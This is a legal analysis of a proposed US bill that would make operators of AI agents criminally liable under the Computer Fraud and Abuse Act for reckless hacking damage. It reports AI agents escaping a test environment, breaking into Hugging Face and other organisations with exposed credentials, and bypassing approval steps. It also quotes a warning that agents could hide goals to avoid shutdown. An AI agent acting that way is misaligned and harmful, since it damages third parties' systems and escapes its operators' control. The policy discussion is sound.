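Under the U.S. Code, impairing the integrity or availability of data counts as damage. The accounting firm's agent would impair the availability of a supplier's delivery records by deleting them, and the integrity of the supplier's invoices by changing their totals.

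Loss is what the victim has to pay or forgo as a result. Suppose the supplier pays a consultant $6,000 to find out what happened and restore the records, and its online shop goes down for a day, costing it $2,000 in sales. Its loss is $8,000. Lost revenue counts only if an interruption of service caused it, so the supplier probably couldn't include sales it lost because a customer left after reading about the break-in.

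The Supreme Court discussed both definitions in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to obtain that information, even if his reason was corrupt. In support, it noted that the definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files, which outsiders typically cause by hacking a system, whereas Van Buren had only misused information.

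Loss was not in dispute in *Van Buren*, but defendants have since cited the remark to argue that a victim's costs count only if they relate to technological harm. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco accepted a version of this argument. The social network X had sued a nonprofit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, for using someone else's login to access data about posts on X. X said it had spent money investigating, but it did not allege that anyone had corrupted the data or disrupted access to it. The judge dismissed the claim.

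Five years before *Van Buren*, the Ninth Circuit took a broader view of loss in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, counting the time Facebook's staff spent analysing and responding to the unauthorized access. The statute supports this view because its definition of loss includes the cost of "conducting a damage assessment" and does not require the assessment to find any damage. A company that finds a stranger's agent on its own servers has a better claim than X had, because it must at least check whether the agent broke something.

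### An agent that only reads files

Suppose the accounting firm's agent logs in to the supplier's system with another customer's password, opens 300 files in search of one invoice and leaves. The supplier notices the login and spends $40,000 on investigators, who find that the agent did not change or delete anything.

A human who did this on purpose would commit the offence of obtaining information. He would face up to one year in prison, or up to five if, for example, he did it for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000. But he would not commit either of the damage offences that apply to intruders, because the supplier has a large loss but no damage. The reckless-damage offence in (a)(5)(B) requires damage, and (a)(5)(C) requires "damage and loss".

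The operator provision, as summarised, requires only damage or loss, so the $40,000 would be enough. If the accounting firm had been reckless, it could be liable for an intrusion that did too little harm to support a damage charge against a human hacker.

A prosecutor might argue that the agent did cause damage. In *Shurgard Storage Centers v. Safeguard Self Storage* (2000), a federal court in Washington State held that copying trade secrets could impair the integrity of data even if the originals stayed intact. The Supreme Court's reference to corrupted files makes that argument harder today. Damage would be much easier to prove if the agent had deleted its login from the supplier's records to hide the visit.

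If loss alone were enough, nearly every break-in that a victim discovers would qualify, because investigating what the intruder did costs money. The loss can also begin long after the intrusion. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion, so any investigation costs presumably began only when they learned of it.

The phrase "damage or loss" may come from subsection (g) of the CFAA, which lets "any person who suffers damage or loss" sue. The bill might require damage for a crime but accept either damage or loss in a lawsuit. The summary does not distinguish between crimes and lawsuits, and its "or" is weak evidence of what the bill would criminalise.

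### Prison terms and fines

The maximum prison terms for the existing damage offences depend on the offender's record and, for two of the offences, on whether the crime caused one of six listed harms.

| Offence | First conviction, no listed harm | First conviction, listed harm | After an earlier CFAA conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A), intentional damage | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
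| (a)(5)(C), damage and loss | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |

The listed harms are:

- loss of at least $5,000 within a year
- actual or potential interference with someone's medical care
- physical injury
- a threat to public health or safety
- damage affecting a federal government computer used for justice, defence or national security
- damage affecting at least ten protected computers within a year

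*If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, puts the CFAA's penalties at between one and twenty years in prison. But someone who intentionally damages a computer can go to prison for life if he knowingly or recklessly causes a death.

The most natural choice would be to give the operator provision the same penalties as (B), the existing recklessness offence. A convicted operator could then face up to five years in prison because of the supplier's $40,000 loss. But (B) applies to people who broke in on purpose, which the operator did not do. The 1994 recklessness offence seems a fairer model, since it also did not require a deliberate break-in and carried at most one year in prison.

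Congress could also punish operators as though they had done what their agents did. If an agent deliberately wiped a database, its operator could face ten years in prison for intentional damage. That would be harsh for someone who was only reckless, and *Staples* suggests that courts would demand more proof of what the operator knew.

According to MeriTalk, Hawley said in his op-ed that his proposal would increase criminal penalties. MeriTalk's article gives no figures, and the October summary does not mention longer sentences. He may have meant that the bill would raise the CFAA's maximums, or only that people who currently face no penalty would face one. The published descriptions support the latter, but only the bill's text could confirm that it raises the maximums.

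A company can't go to prison, so its punishment would mainly be a fine. Under general federal sentencing law, the maximum for an organisation is usually $500,000 for a felony and $200,000 for a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison. A court can instead impose a fine of up to twice the victims' loss, or twice what anyone gained from the crime, if either is higher. Twice the supplier's loss is $80,000, so the limit would probably be $500,000 if the offence were a felony. A fine that large could put the accounting firm out of business but would have little effect on OpenAI.

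The fine would go to the government, and the supplier might have to sue to recover its $40,000 because it might not get the money through the criminal case. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the main federal law on repaying crime victims does not cover the cost of a victim's own private investigation.

### Lawsuits by victims

Subsection (g) lets victims of a CFAA violation sue for compensation and an injunction if the violation involved any of the first five listed harms. The usual one is a loss of at least $5,000, which is how Dickinson Wright describes the claim. A clinic with only $3,000 in costs could sue if an agent scrambled its appointments in a way that could have affected a patient's treatment. Damage to ten computers is not enough on its own for a lawsuit, though it can make reckless damage a felony.

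A victim who relies on the $5,000 threshold can recover only economic damages. The supplier could claim its $40,000, but not damages for its owner's distress. A victim must sue within two years of the intrusion or of discovering the damage.

At present, the supplier would also have to prove that the accounting firm intended the unauthorized access. If the operator provision applied in civil cases, the supplier would only have to prove that the firm was more likely than not reckless. This could be the bill's most important practical effect, since a victim could sue even if prosecutors were not interested.

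Under a new California law described by Alston & Bird, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system generally cannot avoid civil liability solely because the system acted autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, as Common Dreams notes. The state law does not remove the CFAA's requirement of intent.

Subsection (g) bars claims for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Congress added this in 2001, two years after a federal court in Texas let laptop buyers use the CFAA to sue Toshiba over faulty disk controllers that could corrupt data. Toshiba had settled the case for about $2 billion.

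The bar on negligent-design claims should matter little to an ordinary operator. The accounting firm did not design its agent, and the supplier would complain that the firm ran it recklessly. The firm might argue that choosing the agent's permissions was a form of software design, but it would still have to explain why a bar on negligence claims protects someone who was reckless. OpenAI could try the same argument about an agent it both built and ran, but the argument would probably fail if the victim sued over how OpenAI ran the test.

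The bar on negligent-design lawsuits is a much bigger problem for the bill's separate rule for developers. A developer that had reason to know of an agent's hacking capabilities and left out reasonable safeguards has arguably designed its software negligently. If the bill relies on subsection (g) for lawsuits against developers, it will need an exception to the bar.

### Injunctions by attorneys general

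The bill would let courts issue injunctions against attempts and conspiracies as well as completed CFAA offences, according to MeriTalk. A court might, for instance, order a company to stop running an agent until it had closed the agent's route to the internet.

Under subsection (g), only someone who has suffered damage or loss can ask for an injunction. Government bodies count as persons under the CFAA, so a state can already sue if an agent breaks into its tax office. But its attorney general cannot use subsection (g) on behalf of a local business that does not want to sue. The bill would apparently change that, which could matter when a victim, like Hugging Face, is unlikely to go to court.

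The Justice Department already has some similar powers. It has used laws on fraud and wiretapping to obtain court orders against botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have hijacked. Those laws would not fit an agent that breaks into a server to find the answers to a test, because the agent may neither defraud anyone nor intercept messages.

State attorneys general can also use their own states' laws. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI on what Dickinson Wright describes as a consumer protection theory. He wants to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida.

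An injunction under the bill would need a closer connection to hacking, but it could still be disruptive if thousands of customers used the same agent. The attorney general would have to show that more break-ins were likely, since courts do not normally grant injunctions to punish past conduct. If the summary is accurate, the attorney general would also have to prove an offence, including the operator's mental state, though by the lower civil standard.

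### Attempt and conspiracy

The summary mentions attempts and conspiracies, perhaps because it would be better to stop an agent before it causes damage. But both normally require intent, even when the completed crime does not. For example, a person can sometimes commit murder without meaning to kill, but attempted murder requires that they meant to kill. A merely reckless operator is not trying to cause damage, and one that is trying could already be charged with attempted intentional damage under present law.

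The CFAA sets a penalty for attempting the reckless-damage offence, which makes some sense for human intruders. If the police catch a man guessing passwords to a hospital's network, he intended to get in, even if he was only reckless about what might happen next. A court could decide that intending the entry was enough for an attempt. That reasoning doesn't work for an operator that never intended any entry and meant only to run the agent, which it did.

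Conspiracy raises the same problem, because conspirators must agree on a crime and intend that one of them commit it. Two managers who agree to switch off an approval step have agreed to take a risk, not to hack a supplier. If humans had sent the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the Hugging Face intrusion, those messages would be powerful evidence of conspiracy. But the agents could not form a conspiracy themselves, because that requires at least two persons and software is not a person.

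Attorneys general might be unable to act on near misses. The law firm Dickinson Wright mentions reports that agents scanned the United Nations' website more than 16,500 times. Scanning a site for weaknesses may cause no damage and little loss, and an operator that did not ask for the scans has not attempted a violation. Congress could solve this by adapting the federal law on fraud injunctions, which lets the U.S. attorney general sue someone who is "about to violate" certain statutes.

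### Prison for executives

Murphy may have been thinking mainly of developers when he warned company heads about prison, since the headline of his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, mentions developers. But a developer that tests its own agents also operates them, so its chief executive might face charges under the operator provision too.

Even if a company is convicted, a prosecutor could convict its chief executive only by proving that she personally ran the agent or shared criminal responsibility for running it, and that she had the required mental state. Chief executives rarely start agents themselves, but if she ordered the test, a court might well find that she ran the agent through her staff. If she only approved the department's budget, the prosecutor would probably have to prove she was an accomplice, which generally means that she intended to help commit the crime.

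The prosecutor would also need evidence of what she knew. Even if a court adds together what a company's employees know, it can't attribute that combined knowledge to her. If the head of security emailed her that the test environment had an open route to the internet, and she replied that the results couldn't wait, the prosecutor would have a strong case that she was reckless. If the warning reached only a vice-president, who approved the test without telling her, the vice-president would be the more likely defendant.

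Earlier incidents would help the prosecutor somewhat. Elimu Kajunju's argument to Johnson that companies can no longer plead ignorance applies well to executives, since no head of a leading AI company could credibly claim not to know about the Hugging Face intrusion. But the executive might have believed her own staff had fixed the problem. Her public warnings about the dangers of AI would be even weaker evidence, because a speech about human extinction would do little to show what she knew about a network setting.

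Congress has sometimes made it easier to convict executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the president of a national supermarket chain was convicted under food safety law after rats got at food in a Baltimore warehouse. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the violation, and the government did not have to prove that he intended it. He was fined $250. In 2016, a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences under the same doctrine for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

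Common Dreams suggests something similar for AI, asking whether top officers would take more care if they faced prosecution whenever a system they created committed a cyberattack. The operator provision, as summarised, does not go that far. Courts have mostly applied the *Park* doctrine to public welfare offences that require no guilty mind, and they probably would not extend it to an offence that requires knowledge and recklessness.

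Among company heads, those who run very small companies might be the easiest to convict. Suppose a dentist who owns her practice sets up its scheduling agent herself and clicks through a warning that it may log in to other systems. She has personally made every relevant decision, whereas the head of a large AI company has thousands of employees between her and the agent.

Executives of large companies are more likely to face civil claims. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held the company's chief executive, Steven Vachani, personally liable under the CFAA because he was the central figure in the scheme. Florida's lawsuit names both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

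## How the proposed rule differs from the existing offences

The operator provision and the CFAA's reckless-damage offence, (a)(5)(B), both use the word "recklessly", but they begin with very different acts. The last row of this table is based on MeriTalk's summary of the bill, and the other rows are based on the statute.

| Offence | First act | Mental state for the first act | Result | Mental state for the result |
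|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Knowingly | Damage, without authorization | Intentionally |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization | Intentionally | Damage | Recklessly |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a protected computer without authorization | Intentionally | Damage and loss | None stated |
| Operator provision | Running an AI agent | Knowingly | Computer hacking damage or loss | Recklessly |

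### Where the blame lies

Subparagraph (B) of the CFAA already requires only recklessness about harm, and subparagraph (C) requires no mental state about harm. On that point, a prosecutor would have more to prove under the operator provision than under (C).

The larger change is to the first act. Under (B) and (C), that act is a deliberate break-in, which is wrong in itself. The operator provision apparently replaces the break-in with running an AI agent, a lawful activity that many people do every working day.

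Under (B), recklessness makes an already wrongful intrusion more serious. If the prosecutor fails to prove recklessness, an intruder who caused both damage and loss is still guilty under (C). An operator who was not reckless has merely used a piece of software, so under the operator provision recklessness would be the main thing separating a crime from ordinary business.

(A) also begins with an act that may be innocent, since people routinely and knowingly send commands to computers, but the act is an offence only if the sender intends to cause damage. The operator provision would combine a first act that may be innocent, as in (A), with the lower mental state in (B). Congress tried much the same combination in 1994 and abandoned it two years later.

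A jury would easily see the difference. The Ninth Circuit's *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model instruction for trial judges, lists intentional access without authorization as one element and reckless damage resulting from that access as another. The government must prove both beyond a reasonable doubt, so jurors who reasonably doubt that the defendant meant to access the computer must acquit him, however reckless he was.

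The access requirement can protect even people who exceed their authorized access. In *Abu v. Dickson* (2024), cited in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer on Computer Crimes* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a person does not commit the offence of obtaining information by exceeding authorized access if he lacks notice that he is doing so. Under the operator provision, the equivalent question might be only whether the defendant knew he was running an agent.

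### A coding agent in a supplier's database

Suppose a furniture maker tells its coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, to fix its billing program, which keeps rejecting a timber supplier's invoices. The agent finds a password for the supplier's database in an old file, logs in and deletes records that it wrongly concludes are duplicates causing the fault. The supplier spends $60,000 restoring them. Nobody at the furniture maker told the agent to enter the database, expected it to do so or had seen it do anything similar.

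The password is a realistic detail. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI lists using exposed credentials among the ways its agents got round access controls.

The furniture maker has not committed the intentional-damage offence in (A). The agent sent a command to delete the records, but nobody at the company wanted them gone. Berris (2023) explains in *Cybercrime and the Law* that the Sixth Circuit has read (A) to require a "conscious purpose" of causing damage. Berris also thinks "knowingly" almost certainly excludes accidental transmissions, such as forwarding an email without realising that it contains malware. The furniture maker did not know about the command either.

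Neither (B) nor (C) applies, because nobody at the furniture maker intended to enter the database. The supplier's harm is easy to prove, since deleting the records was damage and the $60,000 is loss. According to Berris, some courts recognise loss only when service is interrupted, but the $60,000 should count even there because the files became unavailable.

The result would be different if one of the company's programmers had used the password himself, knowing that he had no right to. Berris found little case law on reckless damage under the CFAA, but one of the few examples is similar. In 2019 a federal court in Colorado allowed a claim against a defendant who had allegedly entered another company's systems without authorization and recklessly caused damage by deleting data from its website, accounts and server.

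Under the operator provision, the furniture maker knowingly ran an agent and the agent caused damage. Leaving a password in an old file was careless, but nobody realised the agent might use it. If the offence requires the operator to have been reckless, the company has not committed it. The company could be liable only if a court judged the agent's conduct as though a person had done it.

### Changing the facts

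Now suppose that a month earlier the same agent had entered a customer's server using a password it found. An engineer told the head of engineering about it and asked for a day to remove old passwords from the company's files. The head of engineering replied that the agent would probably do it again, but the billing fault had to come first.

Her reply makes no difference under the existing damage offences, because it shows that she recognised a risk, not that she wanted the agent in anyone's database. But it is very strong evidence of recklessness, because she knew about the danger, could have reduced it with a day's work and ran the agent anyway. The bill would matter most in cases like this, where the furniture maker would probably be liable under the operator provision and under none of the three existing offences.

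If she had given the engineer his day, he might have removed every password he could find and made the agent ask before connecting to any outside system. Suppose the agent then finds another password in a scanned contract and uses an unknown software flaw to bypass the approval step. The supplier's bill is still $60,000, but the company was not reckless, because it took the warning seriously. It would be safe under all four rows, again unless the court looked at the agent's conduct instead of the operator's.

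(B) and (C) can apply if somebody intends the entry, even when an agent carries it out. Say the purchasing manager tells the agent to log in with the supplier's password and copy the supplier's price list, knowing the company has no permission. The agent copies the list and, unasked, deletes some records. If the manager had no idea it might delete anything, a prosecutor could use (C). If he knew the agent often altered databases it was only supposed to read, (B) would fit too.

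Finally, suppose the furniture maker's owner owes the supplier money and orders the agent to delete the records of the debt. He intends the damage, so he has committed the offence in (A). The operator provision would probably cover him as well, since proof of intent normally also proves recklessness. But a prosecutor would hardly need it, because existing law already covers people who deliberately use agents to commit crimes.

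### If the bill keeps an access element

The summary refers to "computer hacking damage or loss", and "hacking" may mean that the agent must have entered a computer without authorization. That would matter if, for example, the supplier had given the furniture maker the password to check stock levels and accidentally left the account able to delete records.

A programmer who recklessly deleted records through that account would not commit the damage offence in (B) or (C), because he had permission to be in the database. If the operator provision had no access element, the furniture maker could be criminally liable for recklessly delegating the task to an agent that did the same thing. Requiring the agent's access to be unauthorized would prevent this odd result.

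Such a requirement would still leave open what the operator must have known or suspected about the unauthorized access. Suppose the agent had twice deleted the furniture maker's own records but had never gone outside the company's systems. The head of engineering might then be reckless about deletion without being aware of any serious risk of a break-in. She would be guilty if the bill required recklessness only about damage, but not if it also required recklessness about the unauthorized access. The second version seems better suited to a hacking law, and it would still cover the company that ignored a warning about an earlier break-in.

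If the bill required the operator to intend the access, it would do little more than repeat (B). It also would not cover the furniture maker that ignored the warning or, on the facts known so far, OpenAI.

A broader reading of "knowingly" would have a similar effect. If the operator must know that its agent is prone to break into computers, running that agent is itself less innocent, and recklessness need not be the only basis for blame. In the furniture maker's case, the head of engineering's reply could help prove both knowledge and recklessness. If the operator must know that a break-in is happening, the offence comes close to (B), since the operator has decided to let it continue. Hawley's proposal for criminal charges, as MeriTalk described it, roughly follows this approach.

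These details matter more because the CFAA does not require much damage. The U.S. Sentencing Commission cites *United States v. Soybel* (2021), in which a man caused damage by sending a command that changed a password and temporarily locked one authorised user out of a website. Congress may reasonably have little sympathy for a person who breaks in to do that, but a company whose agent resets a supplier's password while fixing a bill is in a different position. The recklessness requirement might be its only protection from a criminal charge.

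### Other crimes of recklessness

Criminal law often punishes people for doing lawful things recklessly, such as driving. In California, reckless driving means driving with "willful or wanton disregard" for the safety of people or property. A driver with a licence, a sound car and a good reason for his journey can still be guilty, because the offence lies in how he drives. The operator provision would work in much the same way.

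The operator provision, as summarised, is narrower than reckless driving in one respect, because it requires damage or loss. The police can arrest the driver for racing past a school even if he hits nothing, but the furniture maker could run its agent recklessly for a year without committing an offence if the agent caused no damage or loss.

A jury would also find it easier to judge the driver. Most jurors drive, speed limits give them a measure of what is normal, and witnesses can describe what the car did. The furniture maker's recklessness lies in decisions it made about passwords and permissions before the agent started. Jurors may know little about how companies ordinarily handle these, and ordinary practice may change within months. A haulage company that sends out a lorry despite a mechanic's warning about its brakes is a closer comparison, because the dangerous decision also comes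 before the journey.

Reckless endangerment is a broader offence. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits it by recklessly doing something that may put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if the activity itself is lawful. The offence would cover an operator that ignored warnings that its agent might shut down a hospital's emergency systems, but it wouldn't cover deleting a timber supplier's records, because that doesn't put anyone's life at risk.

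Some states also punish recklessness about property. In New York, a person who recklessly causes more than $250 of damage to someone else's property commits criminal mischief, and creating a substantial risk of such damage is a separate offence. Both are misdemeanours. If a builder recklessly drives a digger through a neighbour's wall and causes $60,000 of damage, his criminal mischief is still a misdemeanour, though it would be a felony if he had meant to do it. New York's law supports punishing reckless operators whose agents cause only financial harm, but with a lighter penalty than the five years available under (B).

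The federal law on unsafe drone flights, 18 U.S.C. § 39B, passed in 2018, is an even closer match. It applies to anyone who operates a drone and "recklessly interferes with" an aircraft carrying people, in a way that poses an imminent danger to them. The maximum sentence is normally one year in prison, or ten if the reckless operator causes serious injury or death. Like the operator provision, it punishes people who operate a machine, which is usually lawful, for being reckless about what the machine does.

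In January 2025 a man flew a drone towards the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, lost sight of it and hit a firefighting plane with two people aboard. The plane landed safely, and he pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of a drone. Losing sight of the drone is comparable to a company's failure to monitor its agent. But he chose to fly towards the fire, where the aviation authorities had already restricted flights. The furniture maker did not send its agent towards the supplier's database, and no comparable restrictions define where agents may go.

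A drone also has no plan of its own, whereas the coding agent chose to use the password and delete the records. Laws about dangerous animals deal more directly with harm caused by something that acts on its own. In California, an owner who knows the propensities of a "mischievous animal" and fails to keep it with ordinary care commits a crime if it kills somebody who took reasonable precautions. The owner must know that the animal is dangerous, but he doesn't have to want the attack or know when it will happen. A similar rule for AI agents would cover the furniture maker that ignored the warning but not the one that never received it.

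## Arguments for and against punishing reckless operation

Almost nobody has publicly argued for or against the operator provision. Reactions to the bill up to early December 2026 mostly concern developers. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes the bill as imposing penalties on AI developers and does not mention operators. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, according to MeriTalk, but the White House does not seem to have commented on this bill. Before Hawley and Murphy announced their proposal, OpenAI told Roll Call that it looked forward to working with Hawley on federal safety legislation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's comments were about the Perplexity ruling.

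The case for the operator provision therefore draws on broader arguments about AI and liability. It has four premises:

1. AI agents do things that would be crimes if people did them.
2. Under present law, it may be that nobody is liable for them.
3. The people who run agents can reduce the risk.
4. They will do so if they could be held liable.

### Whether an agent's break-in makes its operator a criminal

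Few people dispute the first premise. Paul Ohm's suggestion of replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" supports it, and Johnson writes that a human who did what the agents did at Hugging Face would almost certainly face charges.

But we punish a burglar for choosing to break in, and nobody at OpenAI chose to break into Hugging Face. Keith reports that participants in October's Congressional Internet Caucus panel warned against assuming a developer has criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

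Requiring recklessness avoids this problem, because the provision would then punish the operator for exposing other people's computers to a danger it knew about, which is a wrong of its own. But Ohm's comparison then shows only that the harm is serious enough for criminal law, not that a reckless operator deserves a hacker's sentence. That is another reason to prefer a light penalty, like that of the 1994 offence.

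RedState objects that only the people who commit an act should answer for it, and compares the bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. Its example is a group of hackers in China who impersonate Trump administration officials, and those hackers can be held responsible. The comparison doesn't fit the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the agent acted on its own. It fits better when an attacker hijacks a firm's agent, but in that case the recklessness requirement should protect an unsuspecting firm.

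### Whether hacking law should single out AI

Ohm told senators that the Hugging Face attack was a concrete example of agents exposing gaps in cyberattack laws. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, doubts that changing the CFAA would help, because he thinks hacking laws should be "technology neutral". The CFAA treats an intruder who types every command and one who writes a worm the same way.

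A special rule for AI would produce some odd distinctions. Suppose the furniture maker tidies its billing records with an ordinary script with no AI. The head of engineering knows that the script occasionally connects to a supplier's database by mistake and deletes records there, but runs it anyway. She has not committed any of the CFAA's damage offences, because she did not intend the access. If an AI agent had made the same mistake, she could be guilty under the operator provision, even though the risk she took and the supplier's loss were the same.

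The best argument for treating AI agents differently from ordinary software is that ordinary software rarely breaks into a stranger's computer unless somebody designed it to. Morris's worm guessed passwords because Morris wrote it to, so a person intended the entry. An agent told to reconcile invoices may start guessing passwords without anyone intending it. Congress has also written rules for particular machines before, such as the offence of flying a drone recklessly.

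Congress could make the rule neutral by applying it to all software, but that would make many more people liable. The 1994 offence applied to programs and commands in general, and arguably covered careless employees. A rule limited to AI agents would cover fewer people, but its definition of an agent would be very important, since a defendant could escape liability by showing that his program was only an elaborate script.

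### Ordinary users

Until recently, critics of the CFAA mostly complained that it covered too much. Techdirt calls it a badly worded law that people have used against "anything I don't like on a computer". In 2008 a federal jury convicted Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, of CFAA misdemeanours. She had helped create a fake MySpace profile that deceived a 13-year-old girl, who later killed herself. Prosecutors argued that Drew's access was unauthorized because she had broken MySpace's terms of service. The judge threw out the convictions the next year because, under that theory, millions of people who ignored a website's rules could be criminals.

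The worry is that requiring only recklessness would bring this problem back. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit repeated an earlier warning against turning "otherwise innocuous behavior into federal crimes simply because a computer is involved". The court was interpreting an offence that requires intentional access, which the operator provision apparently would not require.

Prosecutors may have little interest in an accounting firm, but the firm's suppliers might. Techdirt points out that after the Perplexity ruling, a company that wants to keep agents off its website knows it can take legal action against their users, and that a demand letter can work without a lawsuit. Under the operator provision, a supplier's lawyer could accuse the firm of running its agent recklessly and demand $40,000. Even with an excellent defence, a small firm might rather pay than hand over its emails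 and go to trial, because a judge often can't decide what somebody was aware of without hearing evidence.

Supporters can reply that most ordinary users are not reckless, because they don't know their agents might break into anything. That defense should succeed at trial, but it is less useful for answering a letter that threatens legal action.

Congress could reduce the problem by exempting individuals and small businesses, or by setting a minimum loss well above $5,000. Hawley and Murphy talk mainly about large companies, so they might not object. But an exemption would also cover a student who removes a downloaded model's safeguards and lets it loose, even though the student could do as much damage as a company.

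### How much operators can control

Hawley objects to companies describing their products as out of control and then denying responsibility for them. Krishnan reports that Hawley treated the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment as the kind of failure that would lead to recalls or lawsuits in other industries. His argument assumes that the companies could have prevented the escape.

At the same hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, said agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail. Companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. According to LaCasse, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, warned that future agents could hide their goals to avoid being caught or shut down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now heads the AI Futures Project, expects groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that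 attacked Hugging Face. An accounting firm that rents an agent can't predict what it will do if even the leading developers can't.

An operator can make its agent safer without understanding it, just as a farmer can mend a fence without being able to predict what his bull will do. The accounting firm decides which passwords the agent can read and whether it can log in to outside websites. OpenAI decided how many agents to run and how to isolate them. An operator that knows it can't predict its agent has more reason to limit what the agent can reach.

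Recklessness requires a gross deviation from law-abiding behaviour as well as awareness of the risk, and a firm that uses a popular agent with sensible settings does not deviate much from such behaviour. Without that requirement, one could extend this reply to argue that everybody who runs an agent is reckless, because everybody who follows the news knows that agents are unpredictable.

The objection is strongest for small operators, because somebody else may be better placed to fix the problem. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility could fall on the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. If an approval step has a flaw, its vendor can fix it for every customer at once, whereas a customer might not know about it. The premise that operators can reduce the risk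 is therefore much more convincing for a company testing its own models than for a clerk who cannot change the settings.

### Whether liability would make operators more careful

Hawley said that under the bill AI companies "will have every incentive to keep their products safe". At the hearing he predicted only that developers who knew they would be liable might give "a little bit more attention" to how they train their models. The White House prefers voluntary commitments. Krishnan reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, dismissed them because a company could decide to stop being "morally bound".

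Some companies would probably take more care if their managers could go to prison. But a recklessness offence punishes people who noticed a danger, which may discourage companies from looking for one. If the operator provision had been in force in July, Anthropic's lawyers might have advised it not to review the transcripts that revealed its models' break-ins, or at least not to publish what it found. Painter wants companies to share more about such incidents so that others can learn from them, but fear of prosecution could lead them to share less.

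The doctrine of wilful blindness is a partial answer, and would be more useful under the operator provision than under the present CFAA. A company that strongly suspected its agents were breaking in and deliberately avoided checking would have a poor defence to a charge of recklessness. The doctrine wouldn't help against a company that never suspected anything because it never looked. To address that, Congress could require companies to monitor their agents and report incidents, perhaps with lighter penalties for those that report quickly.

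Liability also applies only after the damage is done, which is a good argument against passing the bill instead of safety rules, but not against passing it alongside them. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports making AI companies pay for harm but complains that some opponents of regulation now use liability as an argument against it. His example is an interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale, promoted online by David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI. Hawley himself has proposed another bill, co-sponsored by Blumenthal, that would create a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI systems.

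Companies could also be required to carry insurance. The Internet Caucus panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance and liability for nuclear power. An insurer could require precautions before a company ran an agent. But the technology changes quickly, and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses, so one flaw could lead to claims against many of them at once. Insurance also suits civil liability better than criminal liability, because it generally can't cover criminal fines or replace a prison sentence.

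### Security researchers and testers

A university laboratory that removes a model's safeguards to test it is an operator. If its agent escapes, a prosecutor could point out that the laboratory deliberately made the agent more dangerous.

Bailey helped develop the Justice Department's policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, but that policy might not reassure the laboratory. After an escape, people will dispute whether the researchers designed the test to avoid harm, as the policy requires, and victims could sue even if prosecutors don't bring charges. Large AI companies can afford lawyers to assess each test, but a graduate student who can't may choose a different research subject.

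Supporters of the provision can say that the recklessness standard already protects careful researchers, because it requires an unjustifiable risk. A researcher who disconnects the test computers and checks that they are offline has taken the obvious precaution. Supporters can add that the threat of prosecution should stop researchers from running a dangerous model on a computer with an open internet connection. The harder cases are tests that need a connection, for example to see how an agent behaves on real websites. Congress could exempt tests that meet a published standard of containment, though somebody would have to keep revising the standard as models improved.

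### Competition with China

At the September hearing, several Republicans worried more about China than about liability. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa said the United States must keep innovating and not fall behind, and Senator Rick Scott of Florida made a similar point. RedState argues that heavy penalties would have a "chilling effect" on a technology over which the United States and China are in a kind of arms race.

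The objection mainly concerns developers, and RedState does not estimate how much they would slow down. The operator provision might cause much less delay. The furniture maker could have prevented the second break-in with one day's work on its old passwords. A leading developer would lose more time, because it might have to delay a large test until it had isolated the environment properly. A Chinese competitor could run the same test with little fear of American prosecution. The CFAA can apply to hackers abroad, but it has little effect if the United States can't arrest them.

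However, American companies are among the victims too. The United States would not compete better if its own agents shut down its banks, to use one of Hawley's examples. Kokotajlo told the hearing that making American developers put less effort into improving their models could also slow China's progress, presumably because Chinese developers learn from American ones. The China argument is a reason to keep the offence narrow, so that it stops reckless tests and not ordinary ones, but it is a weak reason to let a company ignore a specific warning.

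### Negligence suits

Victims and regulators already have other ways to hold operators accountable. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, told the Internet Caucus panel that the company's conduct matters in negligence law, not the model's. The victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury the law recognises.

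A negligence suit can therefore succeed against an operator that never thought about the danger. The furniture maker that carelessly left a password in an old file would not be liable under the operator provision, on its most sensible reading, but the supplier could still sue for negligence, without having to show a loss of at least $5,000. Because civil courts can divide responsibility, the furniture maker might pay less if the supplier had been careless with its own passwords.

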